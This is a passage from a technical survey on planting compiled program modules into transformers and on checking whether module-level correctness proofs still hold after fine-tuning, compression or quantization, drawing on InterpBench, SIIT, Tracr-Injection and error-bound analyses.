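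Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned language models on arithmetic they were bad at. For example, Pythia-1.4B scored 18.3% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and 79.2% after full fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they estimated how much each edge mattered to the task and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Relative to their initial numbers, edges entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little. The changes became smaller as accuracy rose.

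This suggests that a planted module may survive while other parts of the network start or stop using its output, which would break the proof where the module connects to the rest of the network. But part of the difference between nodes and edges probably comes from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, and an edge can drop out of the top 5% without any change in its own weights.

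Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 by merging the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. The merged circuit and the actual one shared 69 of their 100 most important edges, while the circuits for the two simpler tasks shared 51. So a tester who knows the circuits for the parts of a new task can make a rough guess about where training will change the model.

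Training on a task the model can already do has a different effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". Some of the model's heads copy the right name, Rebecca, and others steer those heads away from the repeated name, Mark. The original model scored the right name 3.55 points above the wrong one. Fine-tuning on correct sentences raised the gap to 6.32 after one epoch and 26.83 after 100. This fits the earlier point that cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins.

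The old heads produced most of this effect. Some backup heads also took on the copying role, but after 100 epochs the original circuit, run on its own in the fine-tuned model, came within 0.41 points of the enlarged one. Training on other material had a smaller and less consistent effect. The gap was 5.39 after fine-tuning to follow instructions, 4.5 after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 3.46 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. In the runs on correct sentences, the learning rate was 0.00001, so weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight by about 6% at most in 100 epochs.

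False examples quickly damaged the same heads. When the training sentences ended with the repeated name, the gap fell to −11.06 in five epochs, and the copying heads promoted the wrong name. When the sentences ended with a random name, the copying heads lost their function within three epochs. Yet on one test sentence the right name still came first, with a score of 21.70 against 21.40 for a name that wasn't in the sentence, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the damage. Chhabra and colleagues found that a few epochs of retraining on correct sentences produced circuits similar to the original.

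Early layers also tended to change less in two other studies. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), when a small transformer moved on to a harder version of its task, its token embeddings were usable almost at once, but its deeper layers still had to adapt. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) measured how spread out attention was in an image model. In layer 12, the spread fell by 20.29% under full fine-tuning at a high learning rate, and by 11.53% under LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

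### A small network copied into a larger one

One experiment comes closer to planting a module. The experimenter trained a small network to play Domineering, a board game in which one player places vertical dominoes and the other horizontal ones. The network also had to predict, for each of 16 sectors of the board, how many more vertical than horizontal moves were available. The experimenter then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one. The new heads and neurons in those layers started with output weights of zero, so at first they didn't disturb the copied part. Training continued on the game but not on the sector predictions.

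The larger network learned faster than one without the copy, but little of the sector information remained in a readable form. At the end of training, a linear probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the sector values, compared with 28% in networks that had started from random weights. The gap shrank throughout training, and three runs per condition were too few to tell whether it would disappear. Rotation can't explain the loss, because a linear probe can find a rotated variable.

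The planted part was itself a trained network, so its sector values never had an exact location or contract, and the experimenter didn't test whether the larger network used them. The result still fits the theory that nothing keeps such values in place once the loss stops rewarding them.

### Risk signs to check before training

- Run the program on the new training inputs and count how often each MLP rule fires. A rule that never fires has only weight decay acting on it.
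- Write a program for the new task, if possible, and compare it with the old one. A module that must give different answers to the same inputs will almost certainly change. One with the same job in both programs is safer, though a high learning rate can still damage it.
- Look for variables that always agree on the new data, as `is_x` and the x entry do. A later layer can switch from one to the other without affecting the loss.
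- Find the last layer that reads each variable. After that layer, others can overwrite the variable's reserved dimensions at no cost.
- Multiply the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. If the result is 0.1, unused weights will lose about 10% of their size.
- Measure each module's gradient on several batches of new data. Under Adam, a small gradient that always points the same way is a warning too.
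- Mark the modules that need exact values, such as the max identifier's test for a count of exactly 4. Small changes upstream can break them.
- Check whether earlier training repeated the same examples many times. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models drilled on repeated solutions lost much of their accuracy when they trained further. Another model, whose outputs had moved three-quarters as far, lost less than two points, so a change in outputs was not a reliable warning.

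## Training methods that hold the modules in place

A network can give right answers without its planted modules, so training it only to give right answers won't protect them. To keep the modules, the training method has to penalize the network for losing them or keep them in weights that training doesn't update.

### Training on swapped values

Interchange interventions can train a network as well as test it. Geiger and colleagues developed interchange intervention training (IIT), which rewards a network for responding to swaps as a program does. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, extended it to strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). SIIT leaves the compiled model alone and trains a second transformer to carry out the same steps in known places:

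1. Align the two models. Each working attention head in the compiled model gets a randomly chosen partner in the same layer of the new network, and each working MLP layer gets the MLP layer in the same position. All other heads and MLP layers in the new network are spare.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Pick a working module, replace its output on the base input with its output on the source input, and do the same to its partner. Penalize the new network if its final output differs from the compiled model's.
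3. Pick a spare part and replace its output in the same way. Penalize any departure from the correct answer for the base input.
4. Run the new network on the base input without a swap, and penalize errors.

Write $P$ for the compiled model, $N$ for the new network, $b$ and $s$ for the base and source inputs, and $y_b$ for the correct answer. If $V$ is a working module, $\Pi(V)$ its partner and $U$ a spare part, the three loss terms are

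$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{loss}\big(y_b,\ N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b)\big).$$

The loss function is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones.

The IIT term penalizes shortcuts like the one in the earlier altered frac_prevs model, whose head reads the token code instead of `is_x`. All of that model's answers are correct without swaps, but swapping the MLP layer's output doesn't change them when it should, so the term is large.

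The strictness term covers the nodes outside the circuit, which IIT never swaps. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a three-node network that computes $3x+2$, with only one node in the circuit. The other two could add $x$ and subtract $x$. They cancel on every normal run and when the circuit's node is swapped, so the IIT term is zero, but swapping just one of them changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strictness term, nodes outside the circuit often affected the output, whereas with the term they had almost no effect in the same test.

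These losses constrain the network less than the compiler did. A swap replaces the entire output of a head or an MLP layer, so training determines which part computes `is_x` but not the direction or encoding it uses. It also doesn't determine whether a head works through $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ or both. A contract written for the old `is_x` dimension therefore doesn't apply to the new network, and a tester would first have to find the variable's new direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying the method to subspaces instead of whole heads, which would bring the constraints closer to the compiler's.

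### The InterpBench models

The result was InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers for testing interpretability methods. The circuits in 85 of them come from programs compiled by Tracr. The other transformer uses a simplified version of the GPT-2 small circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence about two people. This transformer has six layers with four heads each, and each step of the circuit occupies a whole layer.

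The 16 main models were trained until they scored 100% on validation data for both interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps in spare parts that left the output unchanged. The 69 models added later scored between about 99.6% and 100% on both. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

The later models used a revised procedure. It added the three losses together instead of updating the weights separately for each one, which made training more stable. It also swapped a random half of the spare parts at once, because others could act as backups when only one was swapped at a time.

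Training was sensitive to its settings. The weight on the strictness term was 0.4 for most of the main models, but 10 for frac_prevs. In a trial with seven programs and ten random seeds, the scores after 20 epochs had an average standard deviation of about nine percentage points for IIA and eight for strict IIA. Scores varied a lot for some programs and hardly at all for others, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a program can't be learned this way.

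### How realistic the weights are

Most weights in a compiled model are zero, while the weights of an InterpBench model closely resemble those of an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues compared the weight histograms of different versions of frac_prevs using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, on each kind of model, removed the parts it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The correlations below measure how closely these accuracies followed those of ordinary trained networks across five programs.

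| Model | KL divergence from ordinary weights | Correlation with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with IIT, without the strictness term | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The IIT models are slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, perhaps because restricting the spare parts makes a network less natural. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

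InterpBench did not measure linearly compressed Tracr models. It objects to linear compression on structural grounds, because the method shrinks the residual stream but leaves heads and layers that were entirely zero unchanged. That is a fair objection when testing whether a tool can distinguish working heads from unused ones. Compression may still be the better choice for studying superposition, because each InterpBench model performs one task and has too few features to show it.

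### Eight successes in thirty

A later attempt to extend the collection had much less success. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied SIIT to 30 candidates from TracrBench, a set of RASP programs that had already supplied 59 of InterpBench's circuits. One program did not compile in time and 21 trained networks failed to reproduce their programs, leaving eight. The experimenters checked this only by reloading each network from its saved weights and comparing its answers with the program's on held-out inputs, without any swaps.

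Leaving out the program that didn't compile, SIIT succeeded on 8 of 29 programs, or 28%. The paper doesn't explain the failures. Too little training, an unsuitable strictness weight, bad seeds and errors in saving the weights could all have contributed. The programs may also have been harder than average if InterpBench had already taken the easier ones from TracrBench. So 28% shouldn't be taken as SIIT's general success rate, but it is a reason not to assume the method will work for a new program.

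InterpBench's own scores give little help in estimating that rate, because a benchmark contains the models that worked. Many of its programs are also very simple. They square each number in a list, double it or take its cosine, which requires only one working MLP layer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* found that 48 of the collection's models had the same circuit, at the level of heads and MLP layers, as eight others. It also excluded one released model as defective. (It counts 84 models from RASP programs and two for the naming task, instead of 85 and one.)

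A tester who trains a network this way should plan for several seeds and several strictness weights, and repeat every check on the saved file.

### Distilling a program into GPT-2

SIIT produces small networks that do one thing. *Tracr-Injection* starts with GPT-2-large, a language model that already handles ordinary text, and trains it to hold a compiled program's variables as well. A learned linear map $M$ translates the language model's residual stream into the compiled model's labelled dimensions. If $h_i$ is the language model's stream after layer $i$ and $c_i$ the compiled model's, the loss that ties them together is the average over the aligned layers of

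$$1 - \cos(Mh_i,\ c_i).$$

The training loss gives equal weight to this term, a loss on the task's answers, and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

The model may not use a variable even if $M$ can decode it. To discourage this, the method splits the residual stream after the last aligned layer into the part that $M$ reads and the remainder, then replaces the remainder with that of another example in the batch. Later layers can then get reliable information about the current input only from the part that $M$ reads.

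The three programs count the x's in a string, add two numbers, and check whether each kind of bracket balances. Training took about ten hours per program on one GPU. Accuracy was 99.2% for counting, 95.0% for addition and 99.9% for brackets, compared with 99.8%, 99.7% and 100% for a baseline fine-tuned without the compiled model. Ordinary language ability barely changed. Perplexity on a separate text (lower means better prediction) rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4.

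After training, applying $M$ to the residual stream and taking the largest entry in each group gives the program's variables. For the bracket program, these include the number of brackets of each kind opened and closed so far. Adding noise to the directions that hold the final answer hurt the model more than adding it to the same number of random directions, which suggests that the model uses the answer directions. The noise test doesn't show whether the model also uses the intermediate counts.

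Results on unusual inputs give more reason for doubt. The compiled program solves all four kinds of input below perfectly.

| Input | *Tracr-Injection* | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets with the last one removed | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Sums where a carry runs through every digit | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting strings made only of x's | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting x's, with every y changed to z | 4.6% | 3.0% |

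Changing y to z lowered the language model's accuracy on the counting task from 99.2% to 4.6%. The counting program ignores every letter except x, so the model had not learned the program's rule. The model did better on brackets, scoring 99.1% even when the strings contained a fourth kind of bracket that the compiled program couldn't handle. The compiled algorithm can't fully explain this useful generalization.

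The experiments did not include later fine-tuning on another task or quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Either could make $M$ out of date, because the variables' location depends on both $M$ and the language model's weights.

### Writing a circuit into added dimensions

Sah avoids training by computing a circuit's weights from formulas and adding them to a finished language model. This widens the residual stream from $d$ to $d+K$ dimensions. The original values stay in the first $d$ dimensions, and the circuit uses the other $K$. In both main models $d$ is 2,560, while $K$ is 1,140 in Granite 4.2 3B and 2,555 in Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits are sparse, with 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of either model's size.

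Language models have no free dimensions, which rules out the simpler option of using the existing ones. When Sah cleared room in Granite's original 2,560 dimensions, perplexity rose from 14.3 to 1,742.8. When Sah added dimensions instead, it stayed at 14.3.

Normalization was the main obstacle. RMSNorm multiplies the circuit's values by a factor $\lambda$ that depends on everything else in the residual stream and can vary more than 250-fold. The circuit therefore carries a reference value $r_0$ alongside each number $x$ and works out their ratio, since

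$$\frac{\lambda x}{\lambda r_0} = \frac{x}{r_0}.$$

The extra dimensions also change the average size that RMSNorm uses to scale the original ones. Multiplying the original scaling factors by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$ corrects for this. Without the correction, perplexity on a second set of texts rose from 42 to 82 in Granite and from 30 to 276 in Qwen.

Sah tested the circuits on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications with numbers of up to six digits. With 16-bit arithmetic, the circuit's own digits were right 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% of the time in Qwen. The first whole number in the model's output was right 97.08% of the time in Granite and 99.50% in Qwen. In Granite, the language model sometimes appended digits from the question after the circuit had finished, which made the answer wrong even though the circuit had worked. The unmodified models had scored 15.67% and 47.33%.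 The circuits never switched on in 11,134 tests with text outside their domain.

Unlike the trained networks, these circuits have error bounds. A carry is certain to be right if the total error stays below 0.5. Sah proves that with 32-bit arithmetic the error is at most 0.15 for the values that occur, which go up to 81. With 16-bit arithmetic the worst-case error is 1.43, and the guarantee covers only values up to 28. The proof therefore does not guarantee the high accuracy measured with 16-bit arithmetic on larger values.

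Sah found that quantizing the language model's own weights to 8 or 4 bits left the arithmetic intact as long as the circuit kept its 32-bit weights. Qwen's arithmetic accuracy remained at 100%, and its memory use with 4-bit weights was 8.14 GiB. Other abilities could suffer, however, and with 4-bit weights Granite's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 75.5% to 65.0%. When Sah quantized the circuit's weights too, the circuit failed, with errors of 37.4 at 8 bits and 81.0 at 4 bits. The circuit's weights span a huge range of sizes, and coarse rounding turns the smallest into zero.

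The main experiments don't include any further training once the circuit is in place. Full fine-tuning can change any of the zeros that separate the circuit from the language model, and the language model could then write into the circuit's dimensions. Rotating the layout would do even more damage. When Sah rotated it by 30°, arithmetic accuracy dropped to 0% and perplexity exceeded 100 million, because RMSNorm scales each coordinate separately.

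### Freezing the planted weights

The most direct way to protect a planted module is to freeze its weights, excluding them from both gradient updates and weight decay. The module then computes exactly the same function after training, so its contract still holds for every input that meets the contract's assumption.

Freezing a module does not guarantee that the rest of the model will keep using it as intended. If someone freezes the MLP layer of frac_prevs and trains everything else, another layer may learn to write into `is_x`, and the attention head that reads it will then get the wrong number. The head may also learn to read the token code directly, so that the `is_x` module still works but nothing uses it. These concerns are realistic because `target_pos` appeared to change its encoding in Lindner and colleagues' compression experiments, even though they had frozen every layer.

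Freezing a module therefore has to include its surroundings:

- Freeze the module's own weights, including the zeros.
- Reserve its dimensions by also freezing the weights through which any other part could write to them.
- Freeze the modules that produce its inputs, back to the embedding.
- Freeze at least one later module that reads its output, if the output has to matter.
- Give new skills their own heads, neurons and dimensions. If the network has normalization, the planted module must also tolerate changes of scale, as Sah's circuits do.

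With all of this in place, new training can't affect the frozen chain of modules, though it can still override the chain's answer at the output. Freezing also makes the model less flexible. The max identifier in Jain and colleagues' experiments could have learned its new task by changing one number in its middle block, but not if that block had been frozen.

None of the experiments here involves freezing a planted module and then fine-tuning the rest of the network on a new task, though this would be easy to try on the compiled counter. A less strict alternative, also untested, is to use SIIT. This would mean writing a program for the new task, keeping the modules it shares with the old program in their places, and adding the SIIT losses to the fine-tuning loss.

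| Method | What it fixes | Later fine-tuning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIT | which head or MLP layer computes each variable | no test | no test |
| *Tracr-Injection* | a linear map for decoding the variables | no test | no test |
| Sah's circuits | weights, dimensions and encoding | no test | arithmetic survives if the circuit stays at 32 bits |
| Freezing | the chosen weights | no test on planted modules | rounding still changes frozen weights |

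### Why a perfect score on swaps is not a guarantee

SIIT's two measures are estimated from a sample of inputs, so a score of 100% on both doesn't prove that the circuit is right. InterpBench's validation sets held between about 4,000 and 24,000 inputs. If 4,000 independent random swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.075% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this because training stopped when the validation score reached 100%, so the validation data helped to choose the model.

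Testing every swap quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. The small frac_prevs model has 1,364 possible inputs, which make about 1.9 million pairs of base and source. If the maximum length were ten tokens instead of five, there would be over a million inputs of that length alone, and about a trillion pairs.

More samples from the same distribution also can't show what happens outside it. Gupta and colleagues point out that the strictness loss makes spare parts behave as constants only on the kinds of input used in training. On other inputs, the spare parts may vary and affect the answer. The counting results from Tracr-Injection show how sharply behavior can change on such inputs, although that method used different losses.

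Swaps also test a network only with values that its parts normally produce, so they can miss problems, as they did in InterpBench's model of frac_prevs. In single swaps on test data, each spare part changed the output by 0.05 or more in at most 9% of cases, and most never did. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the spare parts' outputs at once with their averages, none of the model's answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct one. 28.9% were within 0.1 and 84.1% within 0.25, and these errors are large because the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1. Models of programs with categorical outputs did better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%.

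Replacing many parts with averages can push a network into states it never reaches on its own, so the test itself may cause some of this damage. The damage still matters for a proof, because proving a contract that leaves out the spare parts requires knowing what they add. Swapping them one at a time and finding no effect doesn't establish that.

Even checking every possible single swap would not be enough. Suppose a program adds two variables, $u$ and $v$, and two spare parts of the network hold copies of them, $u'$ and $v'$. Let the network's output be

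$$u + v + (u - u')(v - v').$$

On a normal run both brackets are zero and the answer is right. Swapping any one of the four values still leaves one bracket at zero, so the network passes every single-value swap on every input, and all three losses are zero. But with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, replacing both copies with 0 changes the answer from 3 to 5.

Because the revised SIIT procedure sometimes swaps both copies together, it would penalize this network. But it still swaps only one of the program's own modules at a time, so it could miss a similar fault that appears only when $u$ and $v$ change together.

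## Checking whether a module-level proof still holds

A module-level proof covers every allowed input, not just those tried in a swap test. Compression or training can break one of the proof's contracts, or a link where one module's guarantee satisfies the next module's assumption.

### True contracts and a false theorem

In the compiled frac_prevs model, the last MLP layer does nothing. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model to report the fraction of tokens that are *not* x, and training changes only that layer. Let $p$ be the value in the `frac_prevs` dimension. Two neurons are enough to add $1 - 2p$ to it, if one takes the `one` dimension as input and the other takes $p$. The output becomes $1 - p$, which is correct for the new task.

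The contracts for the first MLP layer and the attention head still hold on every input. But the old theorem, that the output is the fraction of x's, now holds only when that fraction is 1/2. The proof fails at its last step, which relied on the final layer adding nothing.

We can repair the proof by adding a contract for the wrapper. The contract guarantees an output within $\varepsilon$ of 1 minus the fraction of x's, assuming that `one` holds 1 and `frac_prevs` is within $\varepsilon$ of that fraction. Combining it with the two old contracts proves a theorem about the new task without re-proving the old ones.

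A wrapper's contract can also expose a shortcut. If Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned counter adds four to the number of a's, then proving from its contracts that it outputs the number of b's requires assuming that every string has exactly four more b's than a's. Anyone can check that assumption against the inputs the model will receive.

The opposite failure is also possible. In the altered frac_prevs model whose head takes its values from the token code, the theorem is true but the old proof is wrong, because the head no longer reads `is_x`. A correct proof would be shorter and would omit the first MLP layer.

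### What each outcome does to the proof

| Outcome | Old contracts | What to do with the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | true as written | reuse them, and recheck the links |
| Moved, directions still orthogonal | true in new coordinates | restate the interface |
| Moved, directions overlap | true up to some interference | restate the interface and bound the interference |
| Re-encoded | the writer's guarantee and the reader's assumption fail | define the new encoding and prove both modules again |
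| Working under a wrapper | true, if the wrapper lies outside the module | add a contract for the wrapper |
| Unused | the module's own contract may be true | drop it and prove the route the network uses instead |
| Replaced | no longer describe the computation | discard them and find a new program |

If a module's weights are identical to the old ones, the tester does not need to check its contract again. The tester still needs to check the links, because another layer may have started writing to the dimensions the module reads. In a compiled model, this means checking that the weights around the module that were zero are still zero.

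Restating an interface means changing how the variable is described in both the guarantee of the module that writes it and the assumption of every module that reads it. A known rotation requires nothing more, but a new encoding needs more care because it can leave less room for error. Suppose a variable with four values, like the re-encoded `target_pos` in sort_unique, changes from a one-hot code to the numbers 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A module that rounds to the nearest valid value could correctly read one-hot entries that were each off by almost 1/2, but it can correctly read the single number only if the error is less than 1/6.

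### How much overlap a contract can survive

A module's margin is the largest error that can't change its result. In a compressed model, a module that reads variable $i$ also picks up $(w_j \cdot w_i)\,v_j$ from every other variable $j$, where $w$ is a variable's direction and $v$ is its value.

Suppose $w_i$ has length 1, the variable is 0 or 1, and the module treats anything above 0.5 as a 1. Interference of $+0.5$ or more could then turn a 0 into a 1, and interference of $-0.5$ or less could turn a 1 into a 0. The contract is therefore safe if, on every allowed input,

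$$\sum_{j \neq i} |w_j \cdot w_i|\,|v_j| < m,$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.5.

Suppose each of the other variables has size 1 when active and overlaps with this one by 0.1, either positively or negatively. With four of them active, a 0 reads as at most 0.4 and a 1 as at least 0.6, so the module always gets the right value. With five active, a 0 and a 1 can both read as 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds. The network might still be right on many inputs, because positive and negative overlaps can cancel, but a proof can use that cancellation only if it also establishes which variables are active together.

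Compression often shortens directions as well. If a 1 reads as 0.9, it is 0.4 above the threshold of 0.5, and the module tolerates three active variables instead of four. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 brings the number back to four.

The assumption that at most four other variables are active is new. The compiled model's contracts didn't need it, since no other variable could affect the reading, but now earlier modules have to guarantee it. One-hot codes help, because each has only one active entry however many dimensions it occupies. For example, when the head in frac_prevs reads `is_x`, the three other active entries are one token, one position and `one`. In a larger program, a module that switches on one extra variable could break another module that doesn't use that variable, so a tester can no longer check each module without looking at the rest of the program.

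The limit of four also holds only if the module rounds its input. The head in frac_prevs takes an average without applying a threshold, so errors in its input carry through to its output. Three overlaps of 0.1 could make it output a fraction of 0.3 for a string with no x's.

In trained networks, the interference can be larger than the signal. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured it in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder, which describes the activations of many layers with one shared dictionary of features. At a typical MLP neuron, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from features. A proof that follows one feature per neuron has to treat the other 70% as error. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for spreading a neuron's input across features raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with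 almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error.

### How errors build up from module to module

An error that is harmless in one module can grow in the next. Let $e_{\ell-1}$ be the largest error in what module $\ell$ receives, $K_\ell$ the most by which the module can magnify it, and $\delta_\ell$ the new error the module adds. Then

$$e_\ell \le K_\ell\, e_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell .$$

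*Interactions between crosscoder features* derives the same recursion for the layers of a network. If the first input is exact and each module doubles the incoming error and adds 0.02, the bounds are:

| After module | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The error after $n$ modules is $e_n = 0.02\,(2^n - 1)$, so it roughly doubles with every module. A variable with a margin of 0.5 is safe after four modules, when the error is 0.30, but not after five, when it is 0.62.

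Errors in early modules add the most to the final bound. The first module's error of 0.02 doubles four times and contributes 0.32 of the final 0.62, while the fifth module's error contributes only 0.02. Making the first module exact would lower the bound to 0.30, which is enough for the proof to hold, whereas making the fifth exact would lower it only to 0.60.

Another remedy is to remove small errors between modules. Suppose an MLP layer computes $2x - 0.5$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Any input within 0.25 of 0 then gives exactly 0, and any input within 0.25 of 1 gives exactly 1. After the third module, where the error is at most 0.14, this layer would remove the error completely. The layer doubles errors in the middle of its range, so a proof that used only its worst-case $K = 2$ would not show that the error is removed. This remedy doesn't work for numerical variables such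 as `frac_prevs`, because any value between 0 and 1 might be correct.

### Attention needs its own bounds

A single magnification factor is nearly useless for attention. Because Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, a tiny change in one score has a large effect when two tokens tie, but almost none when one token scores far above the rest. A contract for an attention head should therefore include the gaps between scores.

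Consider first a head that copies from one token. If that token's score is at least $g$ above the scores of the other $n-1$ tokens, softmax gives those others a combined weight of at most $(n-1)e^{-g}$. Keeping this below 1% takes a gap of 6.8 for 10 tokens and 11.5 for 1,000. If overlap can shift every score by up to $\eta$, the gap may shrink by $2\eta$, so the contract has to require

$$g - 2\eta > \ln\big(100\,(n-1)\big).$$

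An averaging head, like the one in frac_prevs, must also give its selected tokens nearly equal scores. If each score is within $\eta$ of a common value, the fraction the head computes from exact 0s and 1s can be wrong by at most $\tanh(\eta/2)$. Keeping this bound below 0.05 requires $\eta$ to be below about 0.1, or 0.001 before Tracr multiplies the scores by 100. Compression can easily cause larger deviations.

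Gross and colleagues required gaps between input numbers in a proof about transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times the weight it gives the number one lower. If the second-largest number is one below the largest, it gets enough weight to raise a wrong answer's score by around 13. If it is four below, the increase is about 0.3, whereas the right answer usually leads by at least 7. The proof therefore covers only sequences in which every other number either equals the largest or is below it by at least a required gap, typically between one and five. It counts the rest, about 6.9% of all sequences, as errors.

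### A new proof for a compressed frac_prevs

With these bounds, a tester can recheck a compressed frac_prevs model without running every input. The first attention layer is idle, so the vector that reaches the first MLP layer at each position depends only on that position and its token. Four letters at five positions, plus bos, give 21 possible vectors. The tester can run the MLP layer on all of them and record the largest error $\rho$ in the value the head will read as `is_x`.

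The head's scores come from pairs of these vectors. With 20 letter-position combinations doing the attending and 21 vectors to attend to, the tester needs at most 420 scores. They give the largest deviation $\eta$ among the selected tokens and the largest total weight $\omega$ that can fall on anything else. Finally, let $\kappa$ be the largest error from rescaling and interference when the output reads `frac_prevs`. The model's answer is then within

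$$\tanh(\eta/2) + \omega + \rho + \kappa$$

of the true fraction on every input.

For strings of up to ten letters, this takes 41 vectors and at most 1,640 scores, compared with about 1.4 million inputs. None of the compression experiments described earlier included such a check. The check would be harder after fine-tuning, because the first attention layer might no longer be idle. The vector at each position could then depend on the other letters in the string, and the tester would need to bound that influence as well.

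### Why average scores give no worst-case bound

Cosine similarity, probe accuracy and swap tests can show that a contract has failed, but they don't provide the numbers above. For example, average cosine similarity can be 0.999 even when one input in a thousand has a cosine of 0.

Training fits a probe's direction and threshold to the data, while the next module uses the ones already in its weights. If the direction for `is_x` overlaps with the one for the letter "a", a probe can learn to subtract that letter's contribution, which the attention head may not do. Probe accuracy also doesn't measure the margin between the two classes, since it can be 100% whether they are far apart or almost touching.

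Swap tests come closer to what a proof needs, but they still rely on a sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much this can matter. They searched image classifiers for small circuits with outputs within a set tolerance of the full network's. One version of the search checked the tolerance on sampled images, and the other used a verifier to check every possible image in a small region around the samples.

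Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling version stayed within tolerance throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. On the hardest dataset, certification took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second.

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero or to its average value during the search. Between 33% and 63% of the resulting circuits stayed within tolerance for all the values the outside parts could take. A proof that leaves out those parts needs this property.

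In one set of experiments, a circuit was certified by running it alongside the full network and using a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. A tester could compare a planted MLP layer with its changed version in the same way. The verifier would check a small box of inputs around each vector the compiled model produces, wide enough to cover the errors from earlier modules. The experiments used only vision models, so they don't show how well the method would handle attention.

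### Proofs that can be rerun on new weights

The accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues have two parts. The first is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any network of that architecture, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. After retraining, the argument still holds, and only the calculation has to run again. If the network no longer works as the explanation assumes, the number drops, possibly to zero, but it is still a valid lower bound.

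They ran their proofs on 151 one-layer, attention-only transformers trained from different random seeds. Trying all 16.8 million inputs gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof relied on how softmax averages its inputs, so it had to consider only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy and took about $2^{25}$ operations. Considering numbers two at a time instead of three reduced this to about $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy.

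The guarantee fell further when the proof relied on a simplified description of the attention scores. The scores come from a product of four matrices, and nearly all of that product follows a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. When the proof used this pattern, the guarantee was 67.5% with a fairly careful bound on the rest of the product and 31.6% with the bound that took the least computation.

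The remainder is small. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, it changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. But computing that figure requires multiplying the four matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. Bounding each matrix separately and multiplying the bounds gives about 43 with one standard measure of matrix size and 2,732 with another. The leftovers in the four matrices look like noise, so the proof has no basis for ruling out the case in which they all reinforce one another. A better method brought the bound down to 5.67, and a version of it that needs less computation gave 97.

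A compiled model starts with no such remainder, but compression, fine-tuning and the noise that Jain and colleagues added before training all create one.

A weak bound can also mean that the explanation is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations into proofs about networks that had learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In one example, the proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while the proof based on its rival guaranteed 0%. If a proof based on the original program gave a high bound for a retrained compiled model, that would be strong evidence that the program still explains the model. A low bound could result from a replaced module or from loose estimates in the proof.

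### From single layers to a whole transformer

Writing such proofs by hand for every network is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to derive one from a crosscoder instead, by applying the error recursion to its features. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer of the story-writing model but not for the whole model. The paper works out the interference between features explicitly for MLP layers but gives only a first decomposition for attention.

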